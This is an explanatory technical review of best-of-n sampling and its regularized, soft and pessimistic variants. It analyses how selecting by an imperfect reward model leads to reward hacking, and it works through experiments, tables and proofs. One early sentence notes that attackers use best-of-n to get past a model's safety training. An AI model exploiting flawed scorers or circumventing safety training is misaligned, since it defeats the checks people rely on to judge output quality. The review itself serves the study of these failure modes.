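# Regularized, soft and pessimistic variants of best-of-n sampling

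## Best-of-n sampling and why more samples can give worse answers

Best-of-n sampling (BoN) is a way to get better answers from a language model without further training. The model writes n separate answers to the same prompt, a second model scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. Some authors call this reranking or rejection sampling. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) count it as an advantage that BoN works on models one can only query from outside, and that a change in people's preferences requires a new scorer but no retraining of the language model. But generating sixteen answers takes about sixteen times as much computation as generating one.

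Best-of-n sampling is widely used. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe it as a standard way to steer models at inference time, meaning while they answer rather than during training. They add that the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models relies on the same kind of parallel sampling to estimate its reward signal. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, mention that the developers of Llama 2 used answers selected by best-of-n as training data, and that attackers use the method to get past a model's safety training.

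Best-of-n sampling works well when the scores accurately reflect answer quality, but they never do so perfectly. Past some value of n, the score of the returned answer can keep rising while its real quality falls, which researchers call reward hacking. Extra samples then make the answer worse as well as using more compute. A series of modified selection rules, published from 2024 to 2026, are meant to fix this problem.

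### The rule and its ingredients

A language model called the base model, π_ref, writes the candidates. For a given prompt, it writes the answer y with probability π_ref(y). A learned reward model then gives y a number r̂(y), the proxy reward. Developers usually train the reward model on pairs of answers in which an annotator has marked the better one. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards.

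The proxy stands in for the true reward r*(y), the quality one actually wants. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) give examples of what r* might measure, such as how far an answer agrees with human preference, or whether it passes a proof checker or a suite of unit tests. The selection rule has no access to r*.

BoN then draws y₁, …, yₙ independently from π_ref, computes r̂ for each, and returns the candidate with the largest value. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score, or applying any other increasing function to them, leaves the returned answer unchanged.

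### What n buys with a perfect scorer

Suppose for now that r̂ and r* agree and that no two answers ever tie. The n candidates and one fresh answer from the base model are n + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. The fresh answer is best with probability 1/(n+1), so the answer BoN returns beats it with probability n/(n+1). This probability is 1/2 at n = 1, about 91% at n = 10 and 98.5% at n = 64. Increasing n from 64 to 256 adds only about one percentage point.

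A similar argument gives the whole distribution of the returned answer. The rank u of an answer is the share of base-model answers that score below it, so the rank of a random base-model answer is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n candidates has rank at most u exactly when all n of them do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Its rank therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, the derivative of uⁿ, and BoN reweights every base-model answer by this factor. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses this form.

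This factor, the density ratio, is how many times more likely an answer is under the selection rule than under the base model. At n = 10, an answer of median rank becomes about fifty times less likely, and an answer at the very top becomes ten times more likely. The ratio never exceeds n, however inaccurate the scorer is. If the base model produces some bad kind of answer with probability q, BoN therefore returns one with probability at most n·q, because the chance that any of the n draws is of that kind is no larger.

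A gentler measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a selection rule π it is the average logarithm of the density ratio, averaging over the answers that π returns:

D_KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they separate; with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Practitioners read a small value as a sign that the base model's abilities have survived. For BoN the logarithm of the density ratio is log n + (n−1)·log u. The probability that uⁿ falls below any value v is v itself, so uⁿ is uniform, the mean of its logarithm is −1, and the mean of log u is −1/n. The KL divergence of BoN from the base model is therefore

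log n − (n−1)/n,

or roughly 1.4 nats at n = 10, 3.2 at n = 64 and 4.5 at n = 256.

Both formulas need a correction for real language models, whose output is discrete text. Let F(y) be the probability that a base-model answer scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. When no two different answers share a score, BoN returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ. Beirami and colleagues used this to prove that log n − (n−1)/n, which earlier papers had treated as the exact KL divergence, is an upper bound on it, and that n/(n+1) is an upper bound on the win rate. In their smallest example, the model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the reward is higher for 1. However large n becomes, the KL divergence stays below log 2, about 0.69, and the win rate levels off at 0.75 because the BoN and base-model answers so often tie.

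The formulas are nearly exact when the same answer rarely appears twice among the n draws. If no single answer has probability above δ, the error in the KL formula is at most 2n(n−1)δ. Long, open-ended replies rarely repeat for any realistic n. Replies to a prompt like "What is the capital of France?" repeat more often, and in tests the formula was already loose for them at about n = 20.

KL divergence also makes it possible to say what an ideal trade between score and drift would look like. Choose π to maximise E_π[r̂] − T·D_KL(π‖π_ref), where T is the price of one nat. The solution is the exponential tilt, the base distribution reweighted by exp(r̂/T):

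π_T(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r̂(y)/T)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute π_T back in. The objective becomes T·log Z − T·D_KL(π‖π_T), and since a KL divergence is never negative, nothing beats π = π_T. A small T gives a greedy rule, a large T one that stays near the base model.

Nobody can sample from the tilt directly, because picking even the next token would require a sum over every possible continuation of the text (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). BoN approximates it well. Gui and colleagues compared BoN with the tilt that uses the rank u as its reward, which gives the highest possible win rate for a given KL divergence. At equal divergence, the two win rates differ by less than one percentage point, and the gap is widest at n = 2.

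However, that near-optimality is measured by the proxy reward r̂. The tilt is the most efficient way to raise r̂, so if r̂ is wrong about the answers it scores highest, the tilt will still favour them.

### When the scorer is wrong at the top

Suppose that 1% of the base model's answers to an invented prompt are overrated, meaning they have proxy reward 1 but true reward 0. For the other 99%, the proxy reward equals the true reward, and its values are spread uniformly from 0 to 0.9. On the base model's answers, this reward model is exactly right 99% of the time and has a mean squared error of only 0.01, which is excellent by most standards.

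BoN returns an overrated answer whenever the n draws include one. The probability that none appears is 0.99ⁿ, and in that case the best of n ordinary answers has an expected reward of 0.9n/(n+1). The expected true reward is the product, 0.99ⁿ × 0.9n/(n+1).

| n | Chance of returning an overrated answer | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.84 | 0.74 |
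| 64 | 47% | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.99 | 0.07 |

The proxy reward rises with n throughout the table, but the true reward peaks near n = 10, falls almost to its starting value by n = 64, and is close to zero at n = 256. Better search raises the first factor in the product, 0.9n/(n+1), quickly at first, but this factor levels off as it approaches 0.9, while the other factor falls by 1% with every additional draw. KL divergence is a poor indicator of this decline. Between n = 10 and n = 256, the value given by the formula rises from 1.4 to 4.5 nats, while the chance of a worthless answer rises from about 10% to more than 90%.

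Some kinds of error in the proxy reward don't make answers worse as n grows. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) worked out the case in which the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. A higher-scoring answer is then still better on average, but by less than its score suggests. If the noise and the true reward have equal variance, the true advantage is on average half the difference in scores.

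The answer that such a scorer ranks highest tends to have a score that overstates its quality, but drawing more samples never lowers the expected quality of the selected answer. Expected quality can fall only if the scorer makes a different kind of error, such as scoring a small group of bad answers above all the good ones, as in the invented prompt.

### How to tell whether the answers got worse

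We know the expected true reward in the table's last column because the example is invented. Experiments have to measure it, which is easiest when a task has checkable answers. The true reward is then 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its average is the accuracy. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, while selecting answers with a general-purpose reward model called OASST. As n grew, the accuracy of BoN first rose and then fell.

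Open-ended requests have nothing to check answers against, so researchers often use the score of a stronger reward model or judge, called the gold reward, in place of the true reward. This makes large experiments practical, but the gold model is also learned and makes errors, so a drop in gold reward is evidence, not proof, of a drop in quality. How closely the gold model agrees with the proxy reward model that scores the samples varies between experiments. In the experiments of Jinnai and colleagues, three proxy reward models had average rank correlations of only 0.32 to 0.40 with the gold model.

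The remaining measure is the win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons that an answer wins against a reference answer, with ties counting half. It means little unless the judge and the opponent are known. With the proxy reward as judge, BoN wins close to n/(n+1) of its comparisons with the base model, so it appears to improve with every added sample. With the true reward as judge, the win rate in the invented example falls from 0.82 at n = 10 to 0.52 at n = 64 and 0.08 at n = 256. Theoretical papers mostly use the base model as the opponent. Benchmarks tend to use a fixed outside model, so a 50% win rate means that the system matches that model, which may be much stronger or weaker than the base.

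When answers are only right or wrong, expected true reward and win rate against the base model agree, because the win rate is one half plus half the difference in accuracy. When quality is graded, they can disagree, because the win rate counts a narrow win as much as a large one. Sriraman and Block think the win rate is often the better target. Reward models learn from comparisons, which determine the order of answers but give little information about the size of the gaps between them, and it is doubtful that the numerical true reward means anything beyond that order. Proofs usually state their results as regret, the shortfall in expected true reward or win rate relative to a chosen comparison policy, and a regret bound for one measure need not hold for the other.

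### The decline in experiments up to 2023

Gao, Schulman and Hilton were the first to measure this effect carefully. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. When they selected answers by proxy reward, the gold reward, which is the 6-billion-parameter model's score, rose and later fell as the number of samples grew.

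Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward under BoN follows the curve d·(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the proxy. For positive a and b, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested it with n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). They consider its fit to the new data a true advance prediction.

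More preference data raised gold reward and reduced its decline, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Selection improved a 6-billion-parameter policy less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, so the location of the peak seems to depend mainly on the proxy.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how label noise affects BoN using *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator in which large commercial language models replace paid annotators. They trained reward models on the simulator's preferences after randomly flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels, then measured BoN's win rate against Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time. At 25% noise, the win rate peaked at around n = 16 and then fell. They saw no such fall at lower noise levels, and with clean labels the win rate kept rising with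 n.

Jinnai and colleagues put the disagreement in real preference annotations at about 25%, so assuming that a quarter of labels are wrong is not extreme. In their experiments, performance declined beyond n = 32 when the reward model had little training data.

Dubois and colleagues also trained reward models on real human preferences, and the win rate again rose and then fell. When a single GPT-4 prompt served as the annotator instead, the win rate did not decline, even though this annotator agreed with people about as often as people agree with each other. Best-of-1024 also looked much better than reinforcement learning with this annotator, which strongly contradicted the results with human data. A test with a very consistent simulated judge can therefore miss reward hacking altogether. Gao and colleagues did find a decline with noise-free labels, possibly because many of their proxies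 were far smaller than the model they imitated.

The pattern has held up since. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They find that the achievable gain grows like the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. BoN's KL divergence is about log n − 1 nats, so by their formula the useful n can grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The formula levels off without turning down, so it limits the gain from more samples but doesn't show how much worse they can make the answers.

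### One number with two jobs

In plain BoN, n sets how hard the system searches. It is also the only limit on how far the result can move from the base model, since the density ratio cannot exceed n. Searching harder therefore loosens that limit. Earlier work reduced reward hacking by lowering n, but Jinnai and colleagues note that while this brings the output closer to the base model, it also shrinks the improvement.

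In the invented prompt, the best of 256 ordinary answers would be worth about 0.90 on average, compared with 0.82 for the best of ten. But a rule that can return any answer up to 256 times as often as the base model does offers no protection against overrated answers that make up 1% of the base model's output. A limit of ten times would keep them to at most one reply in ten.

Gui and colleagues see an advantage in BoN's implicit restraint, which does not require estimating a KL divergence. Estimates from a limited sample can be badly wrong, and an optimiser that works against a poor estimate will exploit its errors. Gui and colleagues also found that measured KL divergence corresponded poorly to changes readers would notice, such as in the length of answers. Their argument counts mainly against explicit KL penalties, and less against other ways of limiting drift.

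Several rules proposed since 2024 use n only as the number of draws and control caution with a separate parameter: a penalty of strength β, a softmax temperature T, or a cap M on the density ratio. In the best case, n can then grow without limit and the performance guarantee does not weaken. Huang and colleagues call this property scaling-monotonicity and prove that plain BoN lacks it. Choosing β, T or M is still difficult because, as with choosing n in plain BoN, the true reward is not observed.

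## How the chi-squared method did in tests

Huang and colleagues propose a rule of their own, the chi-squared method, which controls caution with a penalty of strength β. It aims for the best trade between the proxy reward and the chi-squared divergence from the base model, which is the variance of the density ratio. The best trade gives each answer a weight equal to the excess of its score over a threshold, divided by β, and gives answers below the threshold no weight. The threshold is the value at which the weights average one. The system estimates it from n base-model answers, then goes through a batch of candidates, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. Statisticians call this procedure rejection sampling. Huang and colleagues call the whole method inference-time pessimism, since it treats high scores with suspicion, and they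 prove a bound on its regret that does not get worse as n grows.

They compared the method with plain BoN on three sets of questions with checkable answers. These were the GSM8K test set, which has about a thousand questions; about two hundred college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam; and 512 random questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Accuracy again served as the true reward.

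The tests used five open base models with 2 to 7 billion parameters: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B, Mistral-7B, Phi-3-Mini and Phi-3-Small. Four reward models supplied the proxy reward. They ranged in size from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to ARMO-RM, which extends an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with Gemma-RM and Llama-RM in between.

For each prompt and base model, Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers in advance. They simulated a run with n samples by drawing n of these answers at random and applying the selection rule, and repeated this 50 times per prompt. At their largest budget, n = 8,192, each draw contains about two-fifths of the pool, so the same top-scoring answers often recur across draws and BoN's accuracy on a prompt depends on only a handful of answers. The standard errors come from the variation between prompts.

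On GSM8K with OASST, where extra samples eventually hurt BoN, the chi-squared method with a tuned β improved and then levelled off as n grew. Its average proxy reward stopped rising at a level that depends on β, while BoN's kept rising. On MMLU and MATH, the method's accuracy was again close to monotone in n, which agrees with the guarantee.

### Results at 8,192 samples

Huang and colleagues then fixed n at 8,192 for both methods and reported the chi-squared method at its best β. They give each result as a percentage lift over the accuracy of the base model. The lift is relative, so a base model that gets 40% of questions right reaches 44% with a lift of 10. Their GSM8K results, with standard errors, were:

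| Base model | Rule | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Chi-squared | 0.87 ± 0.94 | 5.61 ± 0.92 | 12.03 ± 0.90 | 12.44 ± 0.88 |
| Phi-3-Mini | BoN | −5.61 ± 1.13 | 4.10 ± 1.08 | 12.12 ± 0.95 | 13.12 ± 0.96 |
| Phi-3-Small | Chi-squared | 0.25 ± 0.88 | 1.29 ± 0.97 | 5.43 ± 0.93 | 4.79 ± 0.84 |
| Phi-3-Small | BoN | −3.06 ± 1.21 | 1.19 ± 1.08 | 5.71 ± 0.95 | 5.87 ± 0.93 |
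| Mistral-7B | Chi-squared | 4.15 ± 1.77 | 25.41 ± 1.87 | 57.30 ± 1.77 | 53.19 ± 1.77 |
| Mistral-7B | BoN | −12.10 ± 1.96 | 22.46 ± 2.08 | 58.31 ± 1.86 | 63.69 ± 1.76 |
| Llama-3-3B | Chi-squared | 5.20 ± 1.33 | 14.38 ± 1.32 | 27.54 ± 1.28 | 29.66 ± 1.18 |
| Llama-3-3B | BoN | −4.35 ± 1.94 | 11.45 ± 1.78 | 27.43 ± 1.52 | 30.49 ± 1.44 |

With the OASST reward model, BoN did worse than a single random answer for every base model, and the chi-squared method avoided this drop. With Llama-RM, the two methods performed about equally. With ARMO-RM, BoN did better than the chi-squared method for all four base models, by more than ten points for Mistral-7B.

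The tables have 44 such pairs, including those for MMLU and MATH. The chi-squared method has the higher average in 28 of them, BoN has it in 15, and they tie in one. Which method leads depends mostly on the scorer. The chi-squared method leads in 20 of 22 pairs with OASST or Gemma-RM, while BoN leads in 14 of 22 with Llama-RM or ARMO-RM.

Most of these leads are too small to mean much. If we treat the errors of the two rules as independent, the standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, and only six of the 44 gaps exceed twice that value. Five favour the chi-squared method, all with OASST. These are the four GSM8K results in the table and Mistral-7B on MATH, where the lift was 10.32 ± 6.51 against −20.13 ± 8.26 for BoN. The sixth is BoN's lead with Mistral-7B and ARMO-RM on GSM8K. On MMLU, where two hundred questions leave standard errors of roughly 5 to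 11 points, every gap is smaller than its own standard error. Both rules were tested on the same questions, so their errors are probably correlated and a paired test might detect smaller differences, but Huang and colleagues give only the separate errors.

Even where the chi-squared method clearly beats BoN, it may improve little on generating a single answer. For Phi-3-Mini with OASST, generating and scoring 8,192 answers gave no measurable improvement, since the lift of 0.87 was smaller than its standard error of 0.94.

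### A tuned β against an untuned n

The table compares the best β with BoN at a single, very large n, which for a weak scorer is far past BoN's peak. BoN with a tuned n would do at least as well as BoN with n = 1, which returns a base-model answer and so has zero lift. The chi-squared method's lead over tuned BoN therefore cannot be larger than its own lift. With OASST on GSM8K, that lead is at most 0.87 for Phi-3-Mini, 0.25 for Phi-3-Small, 4.15 for Mistral-7B and 5.20 for Llama-3-3B. It would be smaller wherever BoN rises above the base model before it declines.

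Tuning β also helps the method, because a wide enough search can match the base model or BoN, whichever works better. When β is very large, all the weights approach one and the method returns a random base-model answer. When β is smaller than the gap between the two highest scores divided by n, only the top-scoring candidate has a positive weight, so the method returns the same answer as BoN. Huang and colleagues mention no held-out questions for choosing β, so the result at the best β probably also benefits somewhat from chance.

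This makes BoN's ten-point lead with Mistral-7B and ARMO-RM surprising, since the chi-squared method should have matched BoN with a small enough β. The most likely explanation is that the search did not include small enough values of β for this pairing.

The comparison is still relevant to users who want to use all of a large budget without working out when to stop. Huang and colleagues argue that their method lets users do this by setting n as large as the budget allows and tuning only β. But choosing β takes the same kind of true-reward data as choosing n, and they find that BoN with a properly tuned n performs about as well as their method. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, agree that the method struggles to beat a well-tuned BoN for most pairings. Block also co-wrote the 2025 paper with Huang.

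The chi-squared method could still be preferable because a badly chosen β may do less harm than a badly chosen n. Huang and colleagues checked this with answers from Mistral-7B in four pairings of task and scorer, plotting accuracy against n for several values of β. In two pairings, BoN's accuracy never declined as n grew. In the other two, the chi-squared method's accuracy declined less than BoN's over a fair range of β, though removing the decline entirely usually took some tuning.

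### Differences between the tested method and the proved one

At small β, accuracy also dips slightly in the plots as n grows. The rejection sampler accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to its weight, and at a smaller β it needs more candidates before it is likely to accept one. If it accepts none, the algorithm that the theorem covers returns a fresh base-model answer, but the version used in the experiments returned BoN's answer. When n is small relative to 1/β, the sampler often accepts none, so the tested method behaves like BoN and its accuracy can start to fall as BoN's does.

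Huang and colleagues defend this as a reasonable fallback because BoN still does well at small n, but it means that the small-n end of their curves partly shows BoN's performance. The dip doesn't contradict the theorem, which only gives a lower bound on the method's performance. A run that starts above that bound can still fall towards it.

The experiments also used the same n answers to compute the threshold and to do the rejection sampling, whereas the algorithm draws a new set for the second step. This halves the number of answers generated. As β rises, the sampler needs fewer candidates before it accepts one, but that saves little computation overall in the fixed-budget runs, where all 8,192 answers were used to compute the threshold.

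### Why right-or-wrong rewards narrow the gap

Huang and colleagues suspect that the gaps in their tables are small because of the tasks. If the base model gets a question right with probability p, an ideal policy would return only correct answers and could make each of them 1/p times as likely as under the base model. This density ratio is the same for every answer the policy returns, so its average equals its maximum. The guarantee for the chi-squared method depends on the average, and Huang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for BoN that depends on the maximum, so on such tasks the theory gives the chi-squared method almost no advantage. Huang and colleagues expect a larger gap with finer measures of quality, such as whether a proof is correct as well as its final answer, but they did not test this.

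The argument holds for BoN with a well-chosen n, but the tables don't report results for that. The guarantee for BoN allows for a loss of up to √n times the scorer's root-mean-square error, besides the risk that none of the n answers is good. If p is 1/4 and the root-mean-square error is 0.1, the best n by this bound is about ten, ignoring constants. At n = 8,192, the bound on the lost reward is √8192 × 0.1, or about 9. The loss can never exceed 1, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for BoN at that budget. BoN's strong results there with Llama-RM and ARMO-RM need another explanation, which can be found in the scorers themselves.

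### What pessimism costs when the scorer is good

For one GSM8K question, Huang and colleagues plotted the distributions of scores that each reward model gave to Gemma-2-2B's correct and incorrect answers. A reward model is more useful the further its scores for correct answers lie above its scores for incorrect ones. ARMO-RM separated the two distributions most clearly. Its highest score for an incorrect answer was below its highest score for a correct one, so with enough samples BoN would always answer this question correctly. This is only one question, but they call it representative, and the result fits the tables, where BoN held up well with ARMO-RM.

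The chi-squared method's caution can make it less accurate than BoN, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of the base model's answers are correct, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and half are wrong, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.8. A tenth of all answers are then correct and score higher than any wrong answer. With 50 samples, BoN returns a correct answer more than 99% of the time. The chi-squared method with β = 0.0525 has a threshold of 0.6, so wrong answers with scores between 0.6 and 0.8 still have positive weight. It returns a correct answer 76% of the time, and increasing n does not improve this. With β = 0.01, the threshold rises to 0.8, so the method no longer returns wrong answers.

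The loss comes from guarding against mistakes that this scorer doesn't make. The theory is based on the scorer's mean squared error over all base-model answers and covers the worst arrangement of that error, in which bad answers rank at the top. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this can be too pessimistic, especially when the scorer already underrates good answers. But a user without true-reward data cannot easily tell whether a scorer resembles ARMO-RM or OASST, and the best β is very different for the two.

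### The trial on open-ended requests

Huang and colleagues also ran a small trial on 128 random prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. They used Gemma-2-2B as the base model and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. To get a denser signal, they used the base model's own answers as the opponent instead of those of the benchmark's usual outside model. They ran only 5 repetitions per prompt because judging was expensive.

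The results were too noisy to show a difference between the two methods. Huang and colleagues say that the broad trends match those on the other tasks, but the trial is too small to support a claim either way. Their evidence that the method beats BoN at a large n therefore comes almost entirely from maths questions with a weak scorer.

### A head-to-head test by another group

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), from JPMorganChase, is the closest to an independent replication. It compared BoN, the chi-squared method and softmax selection, which picks a candidate with probability proportional to exp(r̂/T). The tests used the same three question sets, the same four reward models and three of the same base models, with n up to 1,024 and 10 repetitions. They also included AlpacaFarm's 805 open-ended prompts, with a reward model trained on human preferences as the gold reward.

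In tests, true reward under BoN and softmax selection tended to rise at first and then fall as n grew. The chi-squared method avoided the fall, but its proxy and true rewards both levelled off early. The pattern was the same on AlpacaFarm with Llama-RM as the proxy.

However, Hsu and colleagues describe a weaker version of the chi-squared method than the original. Their formula leaves out the threshold and makes an answer's weight proportional to its score, or in their proofs to 1 + r̂/β. Under either formula, an answer with a score of 1 is at most twice as likely to be picked as one with a score of 0.5, however small β is. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average score of the selected answer cannot exceed two-thirds. The original method can concentrate on the very top scores when β is small. The simplified formula would produce the early levelling-off, so this test is weaker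 evidence about the original method than it seems to be. The formula would also explain why their chi-squared version changed little when they varied the strength parameter.

Hsu and colleagues describe BoN as consistently prone to reward hacking at large n, whereas in the earlier tables Huang and colleagues found that it matched or beat the chi-squared method at 8,192 samples with the stronger scorers. Both can be true, because BoN can fall from its peak and still do better than a more cautious rule. Hsu and colleagues report their comparisons as plotted curves rather than tables, so the sizes of the differences are hard to judge.

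Their own method chooses the amount of caution separately for each prompt. They model the chance that a score lies within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ), with scores scaled from 0 to 1, and estimate κ from the top √n scores. More than half of all answers score within 0.1 of the maximum when κ is 4, but only one in ten thousand does when κ is 1/4. Their bounds favour the chi-squared rule when many answers score near the maximum. They favour softmax selection when few do, since a cautious rule is then unlikely to return a good answer. The proposed rule moves smoothly between the two as κ changes.

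In tests, this adaptive rule did better than every fixed rule for Mistral-7B with Gemma-RM on MATH. It roughly matched BoN for Llama-3-3B with Llama-RM on MMLU, and behaved like the chi-squared rule for Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-RM on GSM8K. Its estimate of κ is noisy below about 50 samples. It also uses only the proxy scores, and many answers may score near the maximum either because the scorer fails to separate them or because the question is easy and the base model nearly always answers it correctly.

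## Softmax selection (2025)

When few answers score near the maximum, the adaptive rule of Hsu and colleagues behaves like softmax selection. Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, call this simpler rule soft best-of-n and give it a theory. After drawing and scoring n answers, the rule returns candidate yᵢ with probability

exp(r̂(yᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp(r̂(yⱼ)/T).

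The temperature T sets how much a difference in score matters. At T = 0.1, a candidate with a score of 0.9 is about twenty times as likely to be selected as one with a score of 0.6. As T approaches 0, the rule approaches BoN, which always selects the top-scoring candidate. As T grows, the candidates' probabilities approach equality, and the rule approaches sampling a single answer from the base model.

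Softmax selection can also be run by adding random noise to every score and returning the candidate with the highest noisy score. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) point out in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that this gives exactly the softmax probabilities if the noise is T times a standard Gumbel variable, which has a skewed bell-shaped distribution. Softmax selection is therefore BoN with a deliberately less accurate scorer. It doesn't correct any scores, so it can reduce reward hacking only by limiting how strongly the selection follows them.

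### Convergence to the exponential tilt

Write w(y) = exp(r̂(y)/T) for the weight of an answer and Z for the average weight of a base-model answer. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues derive the exact output distribution by a symmetry argument. The rule can return y from any of the n positions, and each position contributes equally, so it is enough to find the chance that the first draw is y and wins, then multiply by n:

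π_{n,T}(y) = π_ref(y) · w(y) · E[n / (w(y) + w(Y₁) + … + w(Yₙ₋₁))],

where Y₁, …, Yₙ₋₁ are the other candidates. As n grows, the average weight in a batch of candidates settles near Z. The expectation then approaches 1/Z, and the whole expression approaches the exponential tilt, π_ref(y)·w(y)/Z. So a simple procedure with n samples approximates a distribution that nobody can sample from directly.

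The size of the error follows in two steps. The function 1/x is convex, so the average of 1/x is at least one over the average of x (Jensen's inequality). Applied to the expectation above, this gives

π_T(y)/π_{n,T}(y) ≤ 1 + (w(y)/Z − 1)/n.

The KL divergence of the tilt from the rule's output is the average logarithm of the left side over answers from the tilt. The logarithm is concave, so a second use of Jensen's inequality moves the average inside it:

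D_KL(π_T‖π_{n,T}) ≤ log(1 + CV²/n).

Here CV² is the variance of the weights divided by Z², which measures how unequal the weights are. For a fixed T, the error is at most of order 1/n. The expected proxy reward also converges, with a relative shortfall of at most m/(m + n), where m = w_max/Z − 1 and w_max is the largest possible weight.

For scores between 0 and 1, CV² is at most sinh²(1/(2T)), which grows roughly like exp(1/T)/4 as T falls. At T = 0.15 this bound is 196, so in the worst case the theorem requires nearly 20,000 samples to guarantee an error of at most 0.01 nats. For the invented prompt, where 1% of answers get undeservedly high scores, CV² is only about 2.6 at the same temperature, and 256 samples are enough.

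Mayrink Verdun and colleagues also claim that the 1/n rate is tight, meaning that no analysis could show faster convergence in general. Their supporting case has only two answers, with rewards 0 and 1. Suppose that the base model gives each with probability 1/2 and that exp(1/T) = 3, so T is about 0.91. The tilt then returns the better answer with probability 3/4. The output of softmax selection is easy to compute exactly here:

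| n | Chance of returning the better answer | Exact KL error | Upper bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.035 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.671 | 0.015 | 0.080 |
| 4 | 0.694 | 0.008 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 0.748 | 0.00001 | 0.0025 |

The bound holds, but the KL divergence falls like 1/n², not 1/n. The derivation of the supposedly tight 1/n rate drops a term of the same size as those it keeps. At n = 4, its approximate probabilities for the two answers are 0.67 and 0.29, which sum to 0.96 instead of 1. The faster rate holds generally because each probability is off by an amount of order 1/n, and for small errors KL divergence depends on their square. The method therefore needs fewer samples to get close to the tilt than the 1/n rate implies.

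### Where BoN falls short of the tilt

The two-answer case is a poor one for showing an advantage over BoN. With two draws, BoN returns the better answer unless both draws are the worse one, so it returns the better answer with probability 3/4, the same as the tilt's value in the table. When there are only two answers, BoN always matches the tilt at some temperature, because a single number describes any policy over them. However, BoN can only reach probabilities of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, whereas softmax selection can also produce the values in between.

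An example with three answers, from Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, is enough to distinguish the rules. The base model gives the answers with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The middle answer is only slightly better than the worst, while the best is rare but much better than both. BoN with n = 5 returns them with probabilities 0.24, 0.54 and 0.23. Its expected reward is 0.28, and its KL divergence from the base model is 0.60 nats.

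The tilt achieves the same expected reward at about half the KL divergence, 0.31 nats, with probabilities 0.51, 0.20 and 0.29. At the full 0.60 nats, its expected reward is 0.37. BoN uses only the order of the scores, so second place out of three counts as an improvement, and much of its divergence goes to the middle answer for little gain in reward. The tilt uses the sizes of the scores, so it moves probability mainly to the answer that is much better. BoN gets close to the tilt only at around n = 50, when it returns the best answer 92% of the time.

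Gui and colleagues' finding that BoN is nearly optimal is consistent with this because they measured win rate. Win rate uses an answer's rank as its reward, and ranks are evenly spread by construction, whereas the gap in the three-answer example comes from very unevenly spaced rewards. Softmax selection is therefore attractive when the size of the differences between scores is meaningful, which is doubtful for reward models trained on comparisons.

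Answer length is a separate difficulty. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues study a simplified model in which the tokens (the units of text that a model writes) are independent and an answer's score is the average of its token scores, each between 0 and 1. Long answers therefore have nearly identical scores. For BoN to have a good chance of beating the average score by ε, n must be at least about exp(2Lε²) for answers of L tokens. With ε = 0.1, that is about 7 samples at 100 tokens and nearly 500 million at 1,000. Selecting token by token avoids this exponential growth, but the scorer has to run at every token. As they acknowledge, real text has neither independent tokens nor additive scores, so these figures don't predict how many samples a language model would need.

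### Bounds for an imperfect scorer

These results all concern the tilt of the score that the rule uses, so if that score is a proxy, the theorem guarantees convergence to the tilt of the proxy, with any errors the proxy contains. Aminian and colleagues analyse this case, in which the proxy r̂ selects the answer and r* measures its quality. They assume both rewards lie between 0 and R_max.

Their first result limits how far the rule can move from the base model:

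D_KL(π_{n,T}‖π_ref) ≤ log(n / (1 + (n−1)·exp(−R_max/T))).

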